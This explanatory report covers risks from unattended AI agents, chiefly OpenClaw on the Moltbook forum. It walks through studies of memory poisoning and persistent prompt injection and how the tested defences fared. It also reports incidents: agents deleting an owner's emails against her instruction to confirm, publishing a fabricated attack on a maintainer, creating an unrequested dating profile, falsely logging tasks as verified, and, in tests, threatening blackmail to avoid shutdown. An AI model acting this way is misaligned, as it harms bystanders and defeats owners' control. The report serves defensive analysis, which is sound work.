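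The text of the post is now in the session among the owner's messages, because the OpenClaw version that Zhang and colleagues tested ran scheduled checks in the same session as the owner's conversation. The next afternoon, the owner finishes some unrelated work and asks the agent to save anything useful from the day. The agent adds a line to its memory file that describes this version as stable but doesn't mention the forum.

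A few days later, the owner starts a new session and asks which version to install. OpenClaw loads the memory file at the start of each session, so the model receives the line alongside the owner's real preferences and recommends the flawed version.

If the owner had asked the agent to search the web instead, the answer would probably have included a link, and the owner could have judged the source. Zhang and colleagues call the loss of that link "source laundering". Each step is something the owner would normally want, and nobody hacked the agent or gave it a harmful instruction.

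A note in memory can affect an agent's work even if nobody mentions it again. In *ZoneClaw*, Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026) put a harmless rule in OpenClaw's memory telling the agent to add a short section on risks and assumptions to written work. They then gave it 30 office tasks that didn't ask for such a section. The agent added the section in 14 of them, compared with none when the rule wasn't in memory. The number fell to zero when the user told the agent not to add the section, and to four when a contrary rule was put in memory. An owner can therefore overrule a remembered rule, but only if they know it is there.

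### One false post on a copy of Moltbook

Zhang and colleagues built a private copy of Moltbook from the forum's open-source code so no real agent would read their false posts. They tested five agents with different personas, all running the 24 January 2026 version of OpenClaw on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5.

The researchers wrote nine false posts in three domains. The software posts recommended versions of real packages with known security flaws. The financial posts favoured one of two invented cryptocurrency services and left out a serious weakness in it. The academic posts cited papers that don't exist. The researchers counted an agent as misled if it later recommended the bad option without mentioning the risk, or cited an invented paper. Claude Haiku 4.5 also judged the answers, and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

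In the first study, the agent read a post during a heartbeat and was immediately asked a related question in the same session. The Bold persona was misled in 61 percent of runs, the highest rate, when a moderator had written the post and every comment supported it. Under those conditions, the average for all five personas was 47 percent, and the Skeptical persona was misled in only 17 percent of runs. An owner's choice of personality can therefore affect security as well as tone.

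Agreement in the comments added more to a post's influence than a moderator's name did. If at least one comment expressed doubt, the post had much less influence, even when a moderator had written it. A sceptical comment may therefore protect other readers even if the post's author never returns to the thread. But Zerhoudi and colleagues found almost no open disagreement on Moltbook, and anyone with several accounts can post agreeing comments.

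Access to web search lowered the average only from 47 to 44 percent. The agents could choose whether to search, and some trusted the post even after searching. On financial questions, Bold's rate rose from 67 to 92 percent with search available, but the percentages imply only 12 runs each, so the difference is three runs.

The other two studies tested whether the claim would carry over to a new session. The agent read the post, did some unrelated tasks, and in most runs was then asked to save its memory. The researchers then started a new session and asked the related question. In one study the agent was sent to read only the false post, and in the other the false post was one of 20 in a growing feed. The table gives percentages for runs without web search, and each appears to be based on 45 runs.

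| What the owner asked the agent to save | Only post: saved | Only post: misled later | One post in 20: saved | One post in 20: misled later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anything interesting, in passing | 27 | 18 | 9 | 4 |
| What it had learned that day | 40 | 24 | 18 | 11 |
| Everything important | 64 | 42 | 13 | 7 |
| Useful findings, after reviewing the whole session | 91 | 76 | 29 | 18 |

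The headline figures of 91 percent saved and 76 percent misled later therefore depend on favourable conditions, in which the agent had been sent to a single post and its owner had explicitly asked for a review of the whole session. Zhang and colleagues describe such a review request as routine memory-saving, but the casual request in the second row is probably closer to how people talk to an assistant. The diluted feed better represents an ordinary forum visit, and the highest rate of later influence there was 18 percent, or 11 percent with web search. That is still a lot for one post, especially as an agent on a half-hourly timer makes many visits.

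The top row serves as a control. Agents that had read the post but saved nothing never gave the bad advice in a new session, so the claim must have reached later sessions through the memory file. Depending on its settings, OpenClaw can also save material without a request, by having a model choose what to keep before it compresses a long session.

Web search helped more in a new session, where it cut the rate from 76 to 42 percent. The rate fell from 73 to 20 percent for financial questions, but only from 80 to 60 percent for software questions. This may be because a search for an invented service finds nothing, which is a warning sign, while a search for a flawed version of a real package finds plenty of genuine pages about the package.

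An OpenClaw update after January removed heartbeat exchanges from the transcript if they ended in the all-clear phrase. In the login example, this would have removed the post before the owner asked the agent to save anything. The update wouldn't help if the agent had found something else worth reporting on the same visit, or had already written the claim into its memory. Zhang and colleagues argue that the shared session remains a risk for these reasons, but their percentages apply only to the January version and to one fairly small model.

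### False claims, hidden commands and changed instructions

The false post in this experiment only makes a statement that the agent may accept as true. A prompt injection, by contrast, is text written for an agent to obey as an instruction, such as an order to forward a file. A filter that looks for commands could catch a prompt injection but would miss the false post, which contains none.

A changed remote instruction file poses a different problem, because the owner has told the agent to obey it. The file consists of commands, so a filter can't simply block them.

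Prompt injections can also last beyond the session in which the agent reads them. In *After the Attacker Leaves*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) hid a single instruction in material, such as an email, that an agent would read during an ordinary task. They then checked whether the agent stored the instruction and acted on it in later sessions, with no further help from the attacker. They used Nanobot, a small open-source agent with a memory file and a heartbeat much like OpenClaw's. The table covers their 30 attacks on the heartbeat checklist.

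| Model | Stored the instruction | Acted on it at the first wake-up | Acted on it at the fifth wake-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| GLM-5 | 12 | 11 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 17 | 15 |
| Qwen3-235B | 28 | 23 | 21 |

The models differed greatly in how often they stored the instruction, but once it was in the checklist they nearly always followed it. An unattended agent that stores a harmful instruction once can therefore repeat the same harmful action at every wake-up. The rate at which GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed stored instructions is based on only four cases between them.

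Part of the result comes from Nanobot's design. Its heartbeat prompt tells the model to carry out every task in the checklist exactly as written, without asking for confirmation, and presents the memory file as standing instructions. A model that follows a planted task is therefore doing what the harness requires. Xu and colleagues also gave the agent almost identical input in each round, so it isn't surprising that the effect lasted. In ordinary use, the files would change and the owner might notice the extra task.

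Ma and colleagues attacked the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, this time in OpenClaw, and succeeded much more often, in 97 of 120 trials. Their planted messages looked like routine updates, such as a new office procedure. In some trials, the agent later completed the owner's task correctly but also sent a copy of an email or chat message to an outsider. In others, it took its answer from a source the attacker preferred. The attacks worked even though the later task ran in a new session with no conversation history.

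The difference probably comes from what the agent read. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often refused to store text that looked like a command, but it readily stored a plausible update in a setting where the agent was expected to learn from its messages. The two harnesses also differ, so the comparison isn't clean, but it supports Zhang and colleagues' view that ordinary-looking information can be more dangerous than an obvious attack.

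In the trials by Ma and colleagues, running on a timer did not make the model easier to deceive. Attacks succeeded in 47 of 60 cases when a scheduled heartbeat started the reading and in 50 of 60 when a user's request did. Unattended reading adds risk because the agent reads a lot and the owner sees little of it.

### How many agents can one post reach?

Zenity, a company that sells security software for agents, measured how far a post could spread on Moltbook. It used only the forum's documented features to post a harmless link that recorded each visit. In under a week, more than 900 distinct endpoints (machines running agents) in over 70 countries had opened the link. Some agents also published their own versions of the post, which spread it further without extra effort from Zenity.

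This shows that one operator can get many agents to fetch a page, but not that the agents would have obeyed a harmful instruction on it or saved anything from it. The link received about 1,400 requests, roughly one and a half per endpoint, so there is little sign that agents kept returning to it. An endpoint count also can't show whether a timer or a person started a visit.

Zenity saw posts remain at the top of Moltbook's "Hot" list for more than two weeks, long enough for an agent on a half-hourly timer to wake 672 times. A single exposure may be enough to change an agent's behavior. When Ma and colleagues repeated a planted email rule over ten daily sessions, the undefended agent was already following it after the first session in all three runs, and it did so in every later test.

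Wiz found an exposed Moltbook database that let outsiders edit posts. An outsider could have put a false claim under a trusted agent's name, in a post that already had approving comments. Those conditions misled agents most often in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. Wiz reported no such case, but if an agent had saved a claim from an altered post, the claim would have stayed in its memory after the database was closed.

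### Pinning the instructions

Pinning an instruction file should protect an agent from later changes to its checklist, because the agent never reads the new version, but the owner has to review updates. Wilson and colleagues ran agents on Moltbook from a local checklist, so the arrangement is practical, but they didn't test it against an attack.

Pinning does nothing about posts, however. An agent with pinned instructions to read the 25 newest posts will still read whatever those posts contain.

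### Keeping scheduled reading out of the conversation

If checks ran in an isolated session, the forum post in the login example would not enter the owner's conversation, so a request to save the day's work would not include it. However, the check would lose the context of that conversation. Zhang and colleagues recommend isolating checks this way but did not test it.

Isolation is not enough if the agent can write to long-term memory during the check. In the trials by Ma and colleagues, the later session ran in a new copy of OpenClaw in a new container, and only the memory files carried over. The planted claims still affected most of the later tasks. An OpenClaw job can also use its scratch to pass a false note to its own later runs, even if it starts with an empty transcript.

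In November 2026, the default "Proactive check" in OpenClaw still ran in the agent's main conversation, with an isolated session as an option. The default makes sense for checking the owner's calendar, where context helps and strangers write little of the text. To check a public forum, the owner would do better to create a separate isolated job and keep it from writing to the main memory file.

### Restricting and labelling memory

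The strictest way to protect memory is to stop the agent from saving anything after it has read untrusted text. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026), a test of attacks on agents' memory, includes a defence that blocks all new memories in any session where the agent has used a tool such as an inbox. The agent then can't complete ordinary requests that require both reading and saving, such as finding a flight confirmation and remembering the departure time. A second defence in the test stores only the user's own messages, which keeps outside text out of memory but prevents the agent from saving notes on its work.

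A less drastic defence in *Trojan Hippo Bench* lets the agent save the information but labels it as tainted. Any later session that retrieves a tainted memory loses access to tools that could send data out. This could prevent a leak but not bad advice, since an agent can recommend a flawed software version without those tools. It would also be awkward in OpenClaw, which loads its main memory file into every session, so one tainted note in that file could disable those tools in all of them.

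Some systems let old memories expire. *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks* (2026), a review of the field, warns that both strong isolation and expiry can remove context the agent needs. For example, a one-month limit might remove a false software recommendation, but it might also remove a note about the owner's allergy.

Recording where a memory came from is less drastic, because the agent keeps the information. The label helps a person who inspects the file, but tests suggest that it has little effect on how the model uses a stored instruction. Xu and colleagues wrapped Nanobot's memory and heartbeat files in a marker that identified them as untrusted. With the marker, Qwen3-235B stored the planted instruction in 56 percent of attacks instead of 79, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 3 percent instead of 17. But once an instruction was in the files, the models were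 about as likely to act on it as they were without the marker. The one exception was GLM-5 with heartbeat tasks, where the difference was within the chance variation between repeated runs.

General advice to treat memory with caution stopped Claude Sonnet 4.6 from storing any of the planted instructions, but the model's score on its ordinary tasks fell from 88 to 79 percent. With Qwen3-235B, the success rate of attacks through the memory file rose from 53 to 72 percent when the model was given this advice.

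Xu and colleagues also told agents they could inspect their memory and remove anything suspicious, but no agent changed or deleted an entry. Hermes has a content scanner and a regular memory review, but the scanner flagged none of 89 files containing the planted text, and the review never removed anything. Attacks through memory succeeded less often in Hermes than in Nanobot, but Xu and colleagues attribute this to the models refusing more often when they had more tools.

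*Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) reports that none of the tested defences prevented the agent from saving the attacker's rule. The defences differed only in whether they stopped the agent from acting on the rule later. Xu and colleagues found that textual defences work mainly at the saving stage, but differences in set-up explain much of the apparent conflict. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, the memory tool's description included an instruction to save organisational rules, and none of the defences checked what the agent saved. A developer who wants to keep planted rules out of memory should therefore start with the instructions that encourage the agent to save them.

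### Separating the reader from the actor

The Moltbook agent eudaemon_0 recommended a design in which one agent reads untrusted text and passes a summary to a second agent. Only the second agent can send messages or take other important actions, and it never sees the original text.

*Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (Cheng and Tsao, 2026) tested a setup in which one agent reads email and a separate agent has the sending tool. The test used 649 emails containing prompt injections that had worked against a single agent. Only two succeeded against the separate agents, and none did when the reader also had to put its summary into fixed fields, such as sender, subject and action items. With fixed fields but no separation, 92 succeeded, so most of the protection came from taking the sending tool away from the reader.

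These figures probably somewhat overstate how well the defence works. Cheng and Tsao chose the 649 emails because each had succeeded once, and some might have failed on a second attempt even with no defence. They also didn't test attacks designed to survive summarising, or attacks on long-term memory. Injected content still appeared in 63.7 percent of the reader's summaries. It led to no unauthorised email in these tests, but a false claim can cause harm even when the summary repeats it accurately.

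Ma and colleagues later adapted this design and several others to attacks on memory. The table adds up their results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 across all four attack scenarios. They measured cost and time separately, using Qwen3.7-Plus in the email scenario, and the table shows both as multiples of an undefended run.

| Defence | Successful attacks, user-started reading (of 60) | Successful attacks, scheduled reading (of 60) | Cost | Time |
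|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 47 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| A monitor reviews each write to memory | 42 | 40 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| Software checks tool calls against the task | 35 | 37 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Software blocks calls that don't depend on the user's request | 54 | 43 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| Separate reader and actor | 31 | 29 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| ZoneClaw | 0 | 0 | 1.7 | 2.3 |

Half of the attacks still succeeded when one agent read the material and a second agent acted on its summary. The summary preserved the planted claim, and nothing stopped the second agent from using it. Splitting the work this way also lowered the score on ordinary office tasks from 50.6 to 39.2 percent, perhaps because the summaries left out details the second agent needed.

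ZoneClaw, the defence that Ma and colleagues designed, controls which memories may guide an agent's actions. The component that reads incoming content can write only to a file of untrusted observations. A gatekeeper, which is another run of the model, compares each observation with the owner's fixed policy and with trusted memory, then decides whether to promote it to trusted memory. The agent that acts receives only the policy and the trusted memory. The system can therefore record that an email proposed a new procedure without following that procedure.

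Across four models, ZoneClaw reduced successful attacks from 372 to 6 in 480 trials, and the agent still completed 458 of the owner's tasks. All six successful attacks were in one scenario with Qwen3.7-Plus. When Ma and colleagues tested the system without the gatekeeper, keeping the source labels but copying every observation into trusted memory, 34 of 60 attacks succeeded, compared with 50 of 60 with no defence.

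The drawbacks are moderate for work that can wait. A run took more than twice as long, which hardly matters overnight but would annoy an owner waiting for a reply. The score on ordinary office tasks fell from 50.6 to 47.0 percent, but the test had only 30 tasks, so the difference could be chance.

The security evidence for ZoneClaw is promising, but it comes from the people who designed it. They tried two kinds of attack that took its rules into account, 15 times each, and none succeeded. With only 30 trials, the true success rate could still be as high as about 10 percent. The prototype also enforces its boundaries inside the agent's own software rather than through the operating system.

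The gatekeeper might also let plain false statements through. In one test, it promoted three harmless facts from emails, including a travel code and a project codename, in all 30 trials. Ma and colleagues conclude that the gatekeeper judges a claim by the instructions it contains. The statement that a software version is stable contains no instructions, so it might enter trusted memory as easily as a codename. They did not test a false recommendation like those in the forum experiment. Their closest scenarios changed which source the agent consulted.

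## What harm have unattended agents done to people?

In the best-documented cases, agents have misrepresented an owner, sent strangers hundreds of unwanted emails, attacked a volunteer software maintainer's reputation and deleted an owner's messages. The evidence comes mostly from the owners or the people affected. The attack on the maintainer is the most serious case, and it is still unclear how much of it the agent's owner directed.

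### A dating profile its owner didn't ask for

Jack Luo, a 21-year-old computer science student in California, set up an OpenClaw agent to explore what it could do. He told it to join Moltbook and other platforms. The agent then created a profile for him on MoltMatch, a dating site where agents look for partners on their owners' behalf, and began screening potential dates. The news agency AFP reported his account in The Star's *Hot bots* (13 February 2026).

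The profile described Luo as someone who would build a person a custom AI tool and take them on a midnight ride to see the city lights. Luo told AFP that he was looking for love, but the profile didn't show who he really was. He had no matches at that point, so there is no sign that the profile had misled anyone else. AFP doesn't report how long the profile was online before he found it.

It is debatable whether the agent exceeded its instructions. "Other platforms" could literally include a dating site, but looking for a partner is very different from joining a forum, and a human assistant would probably have checked first.

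AFP found a more serious harm on the same site, though an unattended agent probably didn't cause it. The third most wanted profile, "June Wu", had nine matches and used photos of June Chong, a freelance model in Malaysia. Chong had no agent and didn't use dating apps. She said she felt "very vulnerable" and wanted the profile taken down. Andy Chun, a professor at Hong Kong Polytechnic University, thought a person had probably made a fake X account with her photos and linked an agent to it. He pointed out that agents on the site could only swipe, match, message and tip. If he is right, the agent kept the fake profile active but didn't steal the photos.

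### Hundreds of thank-you emails

AI Village is a public experiment in which the non-profit Sage gives a group of agents computers, email accounts and a shared goal. On 22 December 2025, Sage asked ten agents to do as many random acts of kindness as they could by the end of the week. According to the project's own record, AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), an act would count only if the recipient confirmed they appreciated it.

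The agents mostly sent thank-you emails. By the end of the first day, Claude Opus 4.5 had sent 11 and Claude Haiku had sent 24. AI Digest puts the week's total in the hundreds. These figures come from a summary that another model wrote, and AI Digest warns that the summary may contain errors. One recipient, Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go, responded in a public post that he couldn't remember the last time he was this angry.

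Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, used the project's logs to reconstruct how the email was sent. Opus 4.5 took about six minutes on Christmas Day, working in several short sessions. It entered the address, subject and text in separate sessions, and after each one it left a note on which fields it had filled in. It then checked that Gmail had reported the message as sent and that its Sent folder had grown from 58 emails to 59. It recorded the act as complete although its goal required it to verify that Pike was glad to get the email, and he had confirmed nothing.

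In its summary, AI Digest names only one recipient who replied warmly, the owner of a chair-caning business. Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, replied "Stop." The programmer Dan Abramov wrote that spamming people was not a kindness and asked the agent to raise the matter with the others.

It isn't clear whether the agents kept sending emails after the first complaint. According to the summary, Opus 4.5 found both complaints at 18:10 on 25 December. But the agent's log shows that it emailed van Rossum at 18:28 UTC that day, so he could hardly have complained about that email by 18:10. An agent's remark about the complaints also mentions a policy that Sage introduced on 26 December, so the agents probably found the complaints that day.

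The new policy banned the agents from emailing anyone who hadn't contacted them first. The agents then began preparing contributions to open-source projects, and Sage banned those too within the hour.

Sage had some warning, because in November it had published an account of about 300 emails that four of its agents had sent to charities and game journalists within two weeks. Most of the emails contained errors. The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so many of the emails presumably never reached anyone. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, told Willison that the team should probably have changed the agents' instructions earlier.

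Binksmith and his critics disagree about how much harm the emails did. He thought they had wasted very little of people's time, and Gizmodo reports that he defended the value of observing how agents pursue open-ended goals. Willison objects less to the errors than to the lack of review, because people outside the experiment were receiving emails that no person had decided to send. Binksmith is probably right about the time, since an unwanted email takes seconds to delete, but Pike's complaint was about being thanked by a machine rather than about lost time.

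### An attack on a maintainer who rejected an agent's code

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer, one of the people who decide which proposed changes go into matplotlib, a software library for drawing graphs that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent named MJ Rathbun proposed a change meant to make matplotlib faster. Shambaugh rejected it because the project requires a person who understands the code to be involved in every contribution. He had also set this task aside as practice for new programmers, and says describing it took him longer than making the change would have.

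The agent then published a post of about 1,100 words on its own blog, accusing Shambaugh by name of prejudice, insecurity and guarding a "little fiefdom". In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the first of four posts about the case, he recounts that the agent had searched his past contributions and looked for personal information about him online. The agent also presented invented details as fact. It later apologised, but the attack stayed online and it kept proposing changes to other projects.

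The agent's owner came forward anonymously in mid-February. In a statement that Shambaugh published, the owner described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. They had told it to find and fix bugs, set its own timers for almost everything, and blog often about its work. When the agent reported a comment on one of its proposals, the owner usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

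The Decoder reports that the owner denied having ordered the attack or read it before publication. The owner's statement is carelessly written, and one line reads "I did tell it what to say", apparently with a "not" missing. The owner says they replied only "you should act more professional" when the agent reported the angry reaction. They left the agent running for six days after the attack and didn't explain why.

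Shambaugh considers three explanations and gives his own odds for each.

| Explanation | Odds | Some of the evidence he cites |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack without being told to | 75% | The owner's denial; research and long posts produced too fast for a person; an apology and no further attacks |
| The owner ordered or approved it | 20% | An anonymous owner with a reason to play down their part, who could message the agent throughout |
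| A person wrote it, or prompted it in an ordinary chat | 5% | No earlier attack of this kind; people posing as agents on Moltbook |

Much of the evidence for the first explanation is only evidence against the third. Shambaugh found that the agent was active on GitHub at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the attack eight hours into that period. As with the Moltbook accounts, this timing is good evidence of automation but doesn't rule out a message from the owner.

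The evidence for choosing between the first and second explanations is weaker. The agent wrote in a comment that its owner's guidance came only after the incident, but the same comment claimed that the agent had deployed itself. The persona file that the owner released matches the one on the agent's blog, apart from some missing lines at the end, but the owner had access to both. The 75 percent figure is therefore a reasonable personal judgement, not a measurement. 404 Media was more sceptical, calling MJ Rathbun an "alleged AI agent" and arguing that people were overhyping such agents in general.

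The persona file, SOUL.md, described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions and not to stand down when it was right, but no instruction to retaliate. OpenClaw's default version of the file includes an invitation for the agent to edit it, and the owner didn't know when the lines about standing firm and free speech had appeared. The agent had spent time on Moltbook early on, so it might have made its own persona more combative after reading other agents' posts, which would be a real case of memory pollution. But nobody has published the file's history, and a person could just as easily have written those lines.

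The attack didn't get the code accepted, and the maintainers later decided the change was too fragile to be worth making anyway. But the attack did persuade some readers. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, usually where someone had linked to its blog rather than to his account or the original discussion. He didn't count them systematically, and commenters may not be typical of readers.

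The technology site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI system had made up. It withdrew the article, and the reporter apologised. A person had been in charge of the article throughout but hadn't checked the quotations against their source.

### An inbox and a phone that couldn't stop the agent

Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, ran OpenClaw on a Mac mini at home. According to Tom's Hardware, the agent was archiving old email from some of her accounts when she gave it another request. ForkLog's *OpenClaw AI Agent Runs Amok, Deletes Meta Researcher's Emails* says she asked it to sort through her overflowing inbox and suggest what to delete or archive. She had told it to confirm before acting, but it started deleting messages.

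Yue tried to stop the agent from her phone but couldn't, and had to run to the computer. In a post on 23 February 2026, which Fortune (2026) and other outlets quoted, she described watching it "speedrun" through her inbox.

Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports her explanation that the inbox was too large. When a transcript approaches the limit of the context window, the harness compresses the older part to make room, which is called compaction. If the compressed version leaves out "confirm before acting", the model continues without that rule. An instruction given only in conversation is therefore least reliable in long jobs, where the agent has had the most time to do damage.

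The explanation is plausible but untested. Yue had deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, and she said she might have missed one.

How much email Yue lost is also uncertain. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident register, puts it at hundreds of messages. AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* lists the event as an attempt to delete emails. Yue's own post gives no number, but it is good evidence that the agent deleted messages against her instructions.

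Yue saw what her agent was doing and tried to interrupt it, so it wasn't strictly unattended. The case belongs here because her only working control was in another room. An owner who was asleep or at work would have found out much later.

### How often does this happen?

Case reports can't show what share of unattended agents have harmed people, because nobody knows how many were running or how many of them hurt someone.

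The reported cases are also a skewed sample. Pike and van Rossum are famous programmers, Yue works on AI safety at Meta, and Shambaugh already understood OpenClaw and had time to publish a reply the same day. He thinks he was unusually well prepared. People without an audience may have suffered similar attacks that no reporter heard about, or may never have learned that an agent was responsible. But millions of uneventful runs would produce no news, so a reader of the headlines could easily overestimate the danger.

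Even in AI Village, which has detailed public logs, the number of complaints is only a minimum for how many people the agents' emails annoyed. Most recipients seem not to have replied, and they may have been pleased, been annoyed or never opened the email.

Researchers can calculate a rate from tests because they know how many runs they started. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, reported 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet across 122 runs. These actions occurred in 10 of the runs, or about 8 percent, with an average of almost two per affected run. They included using fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer.

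That result makes it more plausible that an agent could have attacked Shambaugh without orders, though it can't show that MJ Rathbun did. Like the AI Village emails, it also shows that a test with internet access can affect people who never agreed to take part.

The 8 percent figure is more useful for comparing models or safeguards on the same tasks than for predicting what someone's agent will do overnight in ordinary use. An assistant that checks a calendar every half hour has different tools and fewer reasons to contact strangers than an agent with a difficult task on the open internet. An unsanctioned action also isn't necessarily harmful.

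### What would a person have caught?

A delay before publication would probably have helped Shambaugh most. The owner had asked the agent to blog about its work instead of sending them messages, so the public could see each post as soon as the owner could. If the agent had saved its posts as drafts until the next day, the owner could have read the attack before anyone else. Nothing about the code was urgent, so the delay would have done no harm.

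This assumes that the owner would have read the draft and objected to it. Someone who regularly answered "dont ask me" might have approved it unread, and if Shambaugh's second explanation is correct, the owner had already approved it. The agent tried to involve its owner when people commented on its work, but the owner told it to stop asking. The owner preferred to leave the agent unattended, and a draft folder alone wouldn't have changed that.

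Luo's case is simpler because the agent could have settled the matter by asking him whether he wanted a dating profile, which only he could answer. It could not tell from the request to join other platforms whether he was single, whether he wanted to date, or how he would describe himself to a stranger.

A reviewer would have been less likely to stop the AI Village emails. They were polite, and the one to Pike was full of praise for his work. Binksmith said people had reacted more negatively than his team would have predicted, so a team member might well have approved the first few. A reviewer could still have noticed that the agents were recovering addresses that some developers had hidden from their public profiles. Hiding an address is a fairly clear sign that its owner doesn't want email from strangers, but the agents treated it as a technical obstacle.

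Two agents had sent 35 emails by the end of the first day. A person checking the next morning would have had a better chance than the agents of noticing how few replies had come. Under the rules of the goal, an act with no reply didn't count, so it made sense to stop or try something else. According to AI Digest, the agents interpreted the silence optimistically and sent more.

Much of the harm came from repetition. On Christmas morning, Opus 4.5 emailed the programmer Anders Hejlsberg, then van Rossum, then Pike, about 15 minutes apart. It kept notes between sessions on its progress with the current email, and it began each new session assuming that the email should be finished. A person writing sixty similar letters would probably get bored or start to have doubts, but an agent's sixtieth email takes no more effort than its first. If Sage had stopped the campaign after one day, Pike would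 never have received an email.

Complaints reached the agents in both AI Village and the matplotlib case. Abramov's email arrived in an inbox that an agent was reading, and MJ Rathbun told its owner about the angry reaction. The agents' responses looked appropriate. MJ Rathbun apologized, but the attack stayed online. The AI Village agents changed their plan, but their first alternative to emailing strangers was to send unrequested work to strangers' software projects, and a person had to rule that out too.

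An agent can also wait for a person when it knows it should. After the bans, the AI Village agents built a website where people could ask for help, and emailed Binksmith for approval. They checked for his reply all afternoon, but none came, and they left notes for the next day.

Yue did almost everything one could ask of an owner. She set a rule in advance, noticed the problem as it was happening and immediately tried to stop it. But she had no stop command that worked from where she was, and she was able to limit the damage only because she was close enough to run to the machine.

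### From one attack to many

Shambaugh worries less about his own case than about similar attacks at scale. He argues that one person with a hundred agents could collect personal information, mix in false details and attack thousands of people, and the victims would have no way to find out who was responsible. He also believes blackmail by agents is now a real threat. He cites Anthropic's internal tests, in which models threatened to reveal an affair to avoid being shut down, though Anthropic called those scenarios contrived and extremely unlikely.

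All of this is projection from a single event. MJ Rathbun published its accusations openly and didn't threaten to reveal anything, so the case shows that an agent can produce a personal attack but not that it will blackmail anyone. The best-supported part of the argument is that such attacks take little time and human effort. The agent researched its target and wrote two long posts faster than a person could have, and its owner contributed a few short messages.

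In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint from June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford found that AI systems out-persuaded champion debaters and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. The donations are stronger evidence than a survey of opinions would be, because people gave up something of their own. But the study measured persuasion under test conditions, and it provides little evidence of how often an unattended agent would try to persuade people, or whether they would pay attention to one that approached them uninvited.

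Four comment-farming accounts on Moltbook showed that automated posting can fill a forum. But their audience was mainly other agents, and nobody measured whether the comments changed a person's mind.

Forecasts of mass persuasion assume that a system that persuades people well in a test would persuade them about as well through thousands of unsupervised accounts. That may be true, especially if people don't realise they are dealing with software. But the AI Village agents wrote hundreds of flattering emails, at least some of them tailored to the recipient, and the best-known results were one warm reply and several complaints. The comparison is loose, because the agents were trying to please people rather than persuade them, and they said openly that they were AI. A better test would have unattended accounts contact people who had agreed to join a study, and compare their later opinions or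 donations with those of similar people the accounts didn't contact.

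## Which rate limits and spending limits does an unattended agent need?

An unattended agent needs a separate cap on each thing that can keep growing without supervision, such as runs, spending, posts and people contacted. A cap won't prevent the first bad email, but it can keep the agent from sending dozens more. The harness, the model provider or the platform has to enforce each cap, because a written instruction to stop after ten posts works only if the model counts correctly and follows it.

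### What can grow out of control

| Quantity | How it can grow | Cap | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | Every incoming email starts one | Minimum gap between runs; runs per day | Scheduler |
| Tool calls in a run | The model keeps reloading a broken page | Calls and minutes per run | Harness |
| Tokens | The harness resends a growing transcript at each call | Tokens per run and per day | Harness or model provider |
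| Money | A job falls back on a more expensive model | Dollars per day or month | Model provider |
| Posts | The agent posts at every visit | Posts per hour and per day | Harness and platform |
| Replies in a thread | Two agents keep answering each other | Replies per thread | Harness and platform |
| Messages to one person | The agent follows up on its own unanswered email | Messages per recipient | Email or posting tool |
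| Strangers contacted | The agent works through a list of names | New recipients per day | Email or posting tool |

A timer alone does not reliably cap the number of runs. According to *Heartbeat System*, a guide to OpenClaw, a bug in one February 2026 version made every agent run on the main agent's schedule, regardless of the interval its owner had set. An agent meant to wake every four hours could have woken every 30 minutes. langcraft-flux's *Automation*, an independent description of OpenClaw's code, lists a minimum gap of two seconds between firings. This gap keeps the program from locking up when a job triggers itself endlessly, but it still allows up to 43,200 runs a day.

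Developers often leave these caps out. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) looked for endless loops in the code of published agents. One program called the model again whenever it rejected the model's output, with no limit on retries, time or tokens. A sample assistant from NVIDIA had no cap on rounds of tool calls. In 95.6 percent of the findings, the loop could run up the bill for model calls. These results show that the code permits such loops, but they don't show how often the loops happen in use.

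An agent's resource use can grow without any calls to the model. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers asked an agent to keep a timestamp in a file up to date and watch for it going stale. The agent started two background scripts with no end condition and reported that the setup was complete. A token cap would not have stopped the scripts, because they used no tokens. In another test, a series of emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes disabled the agent's mail server after roughly ten messages. An agent that can run commands therefore also needs limits on storage and on how long its background programs may run.

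### The token bucket

The usual way to cap a rate is a token bucket. Its "tokens" are permits, not the tokens of text that a model reads. The bucket starts with *b* permits, gains *r* permits per hour, and never holds more than *b*. Each action uses one permit, and when the bucket is empty, the software refuses or delays further actions.

Over any period of *t* hours, this guarantees that

number of actions ≤ *b* + *rt*

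The bucket can hold at most *b* permits when the period begins, it gains at most *rt* more, and every action uses one.

Suppose the gardening agent's owner sets *b* to 4 and *r* to 1. The agent can then answer four questions at once, and after that one an hour, so it can post at most 4 + 24 = 28 replies in any 24 hours. If a fault made it try to post every second, at most 28 of its 86,400 attempts in a day would succeed.

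A cooldown is a bucket that holds a single permit. Moltbook limited comments with a 20-second cooldown and a cap of 100 a day. The cooldown alone would allow more than 4,300 comments a day, so the daily cap matters far more. An agent that comments every 20 seconds reaches the cap in 33 minutes.

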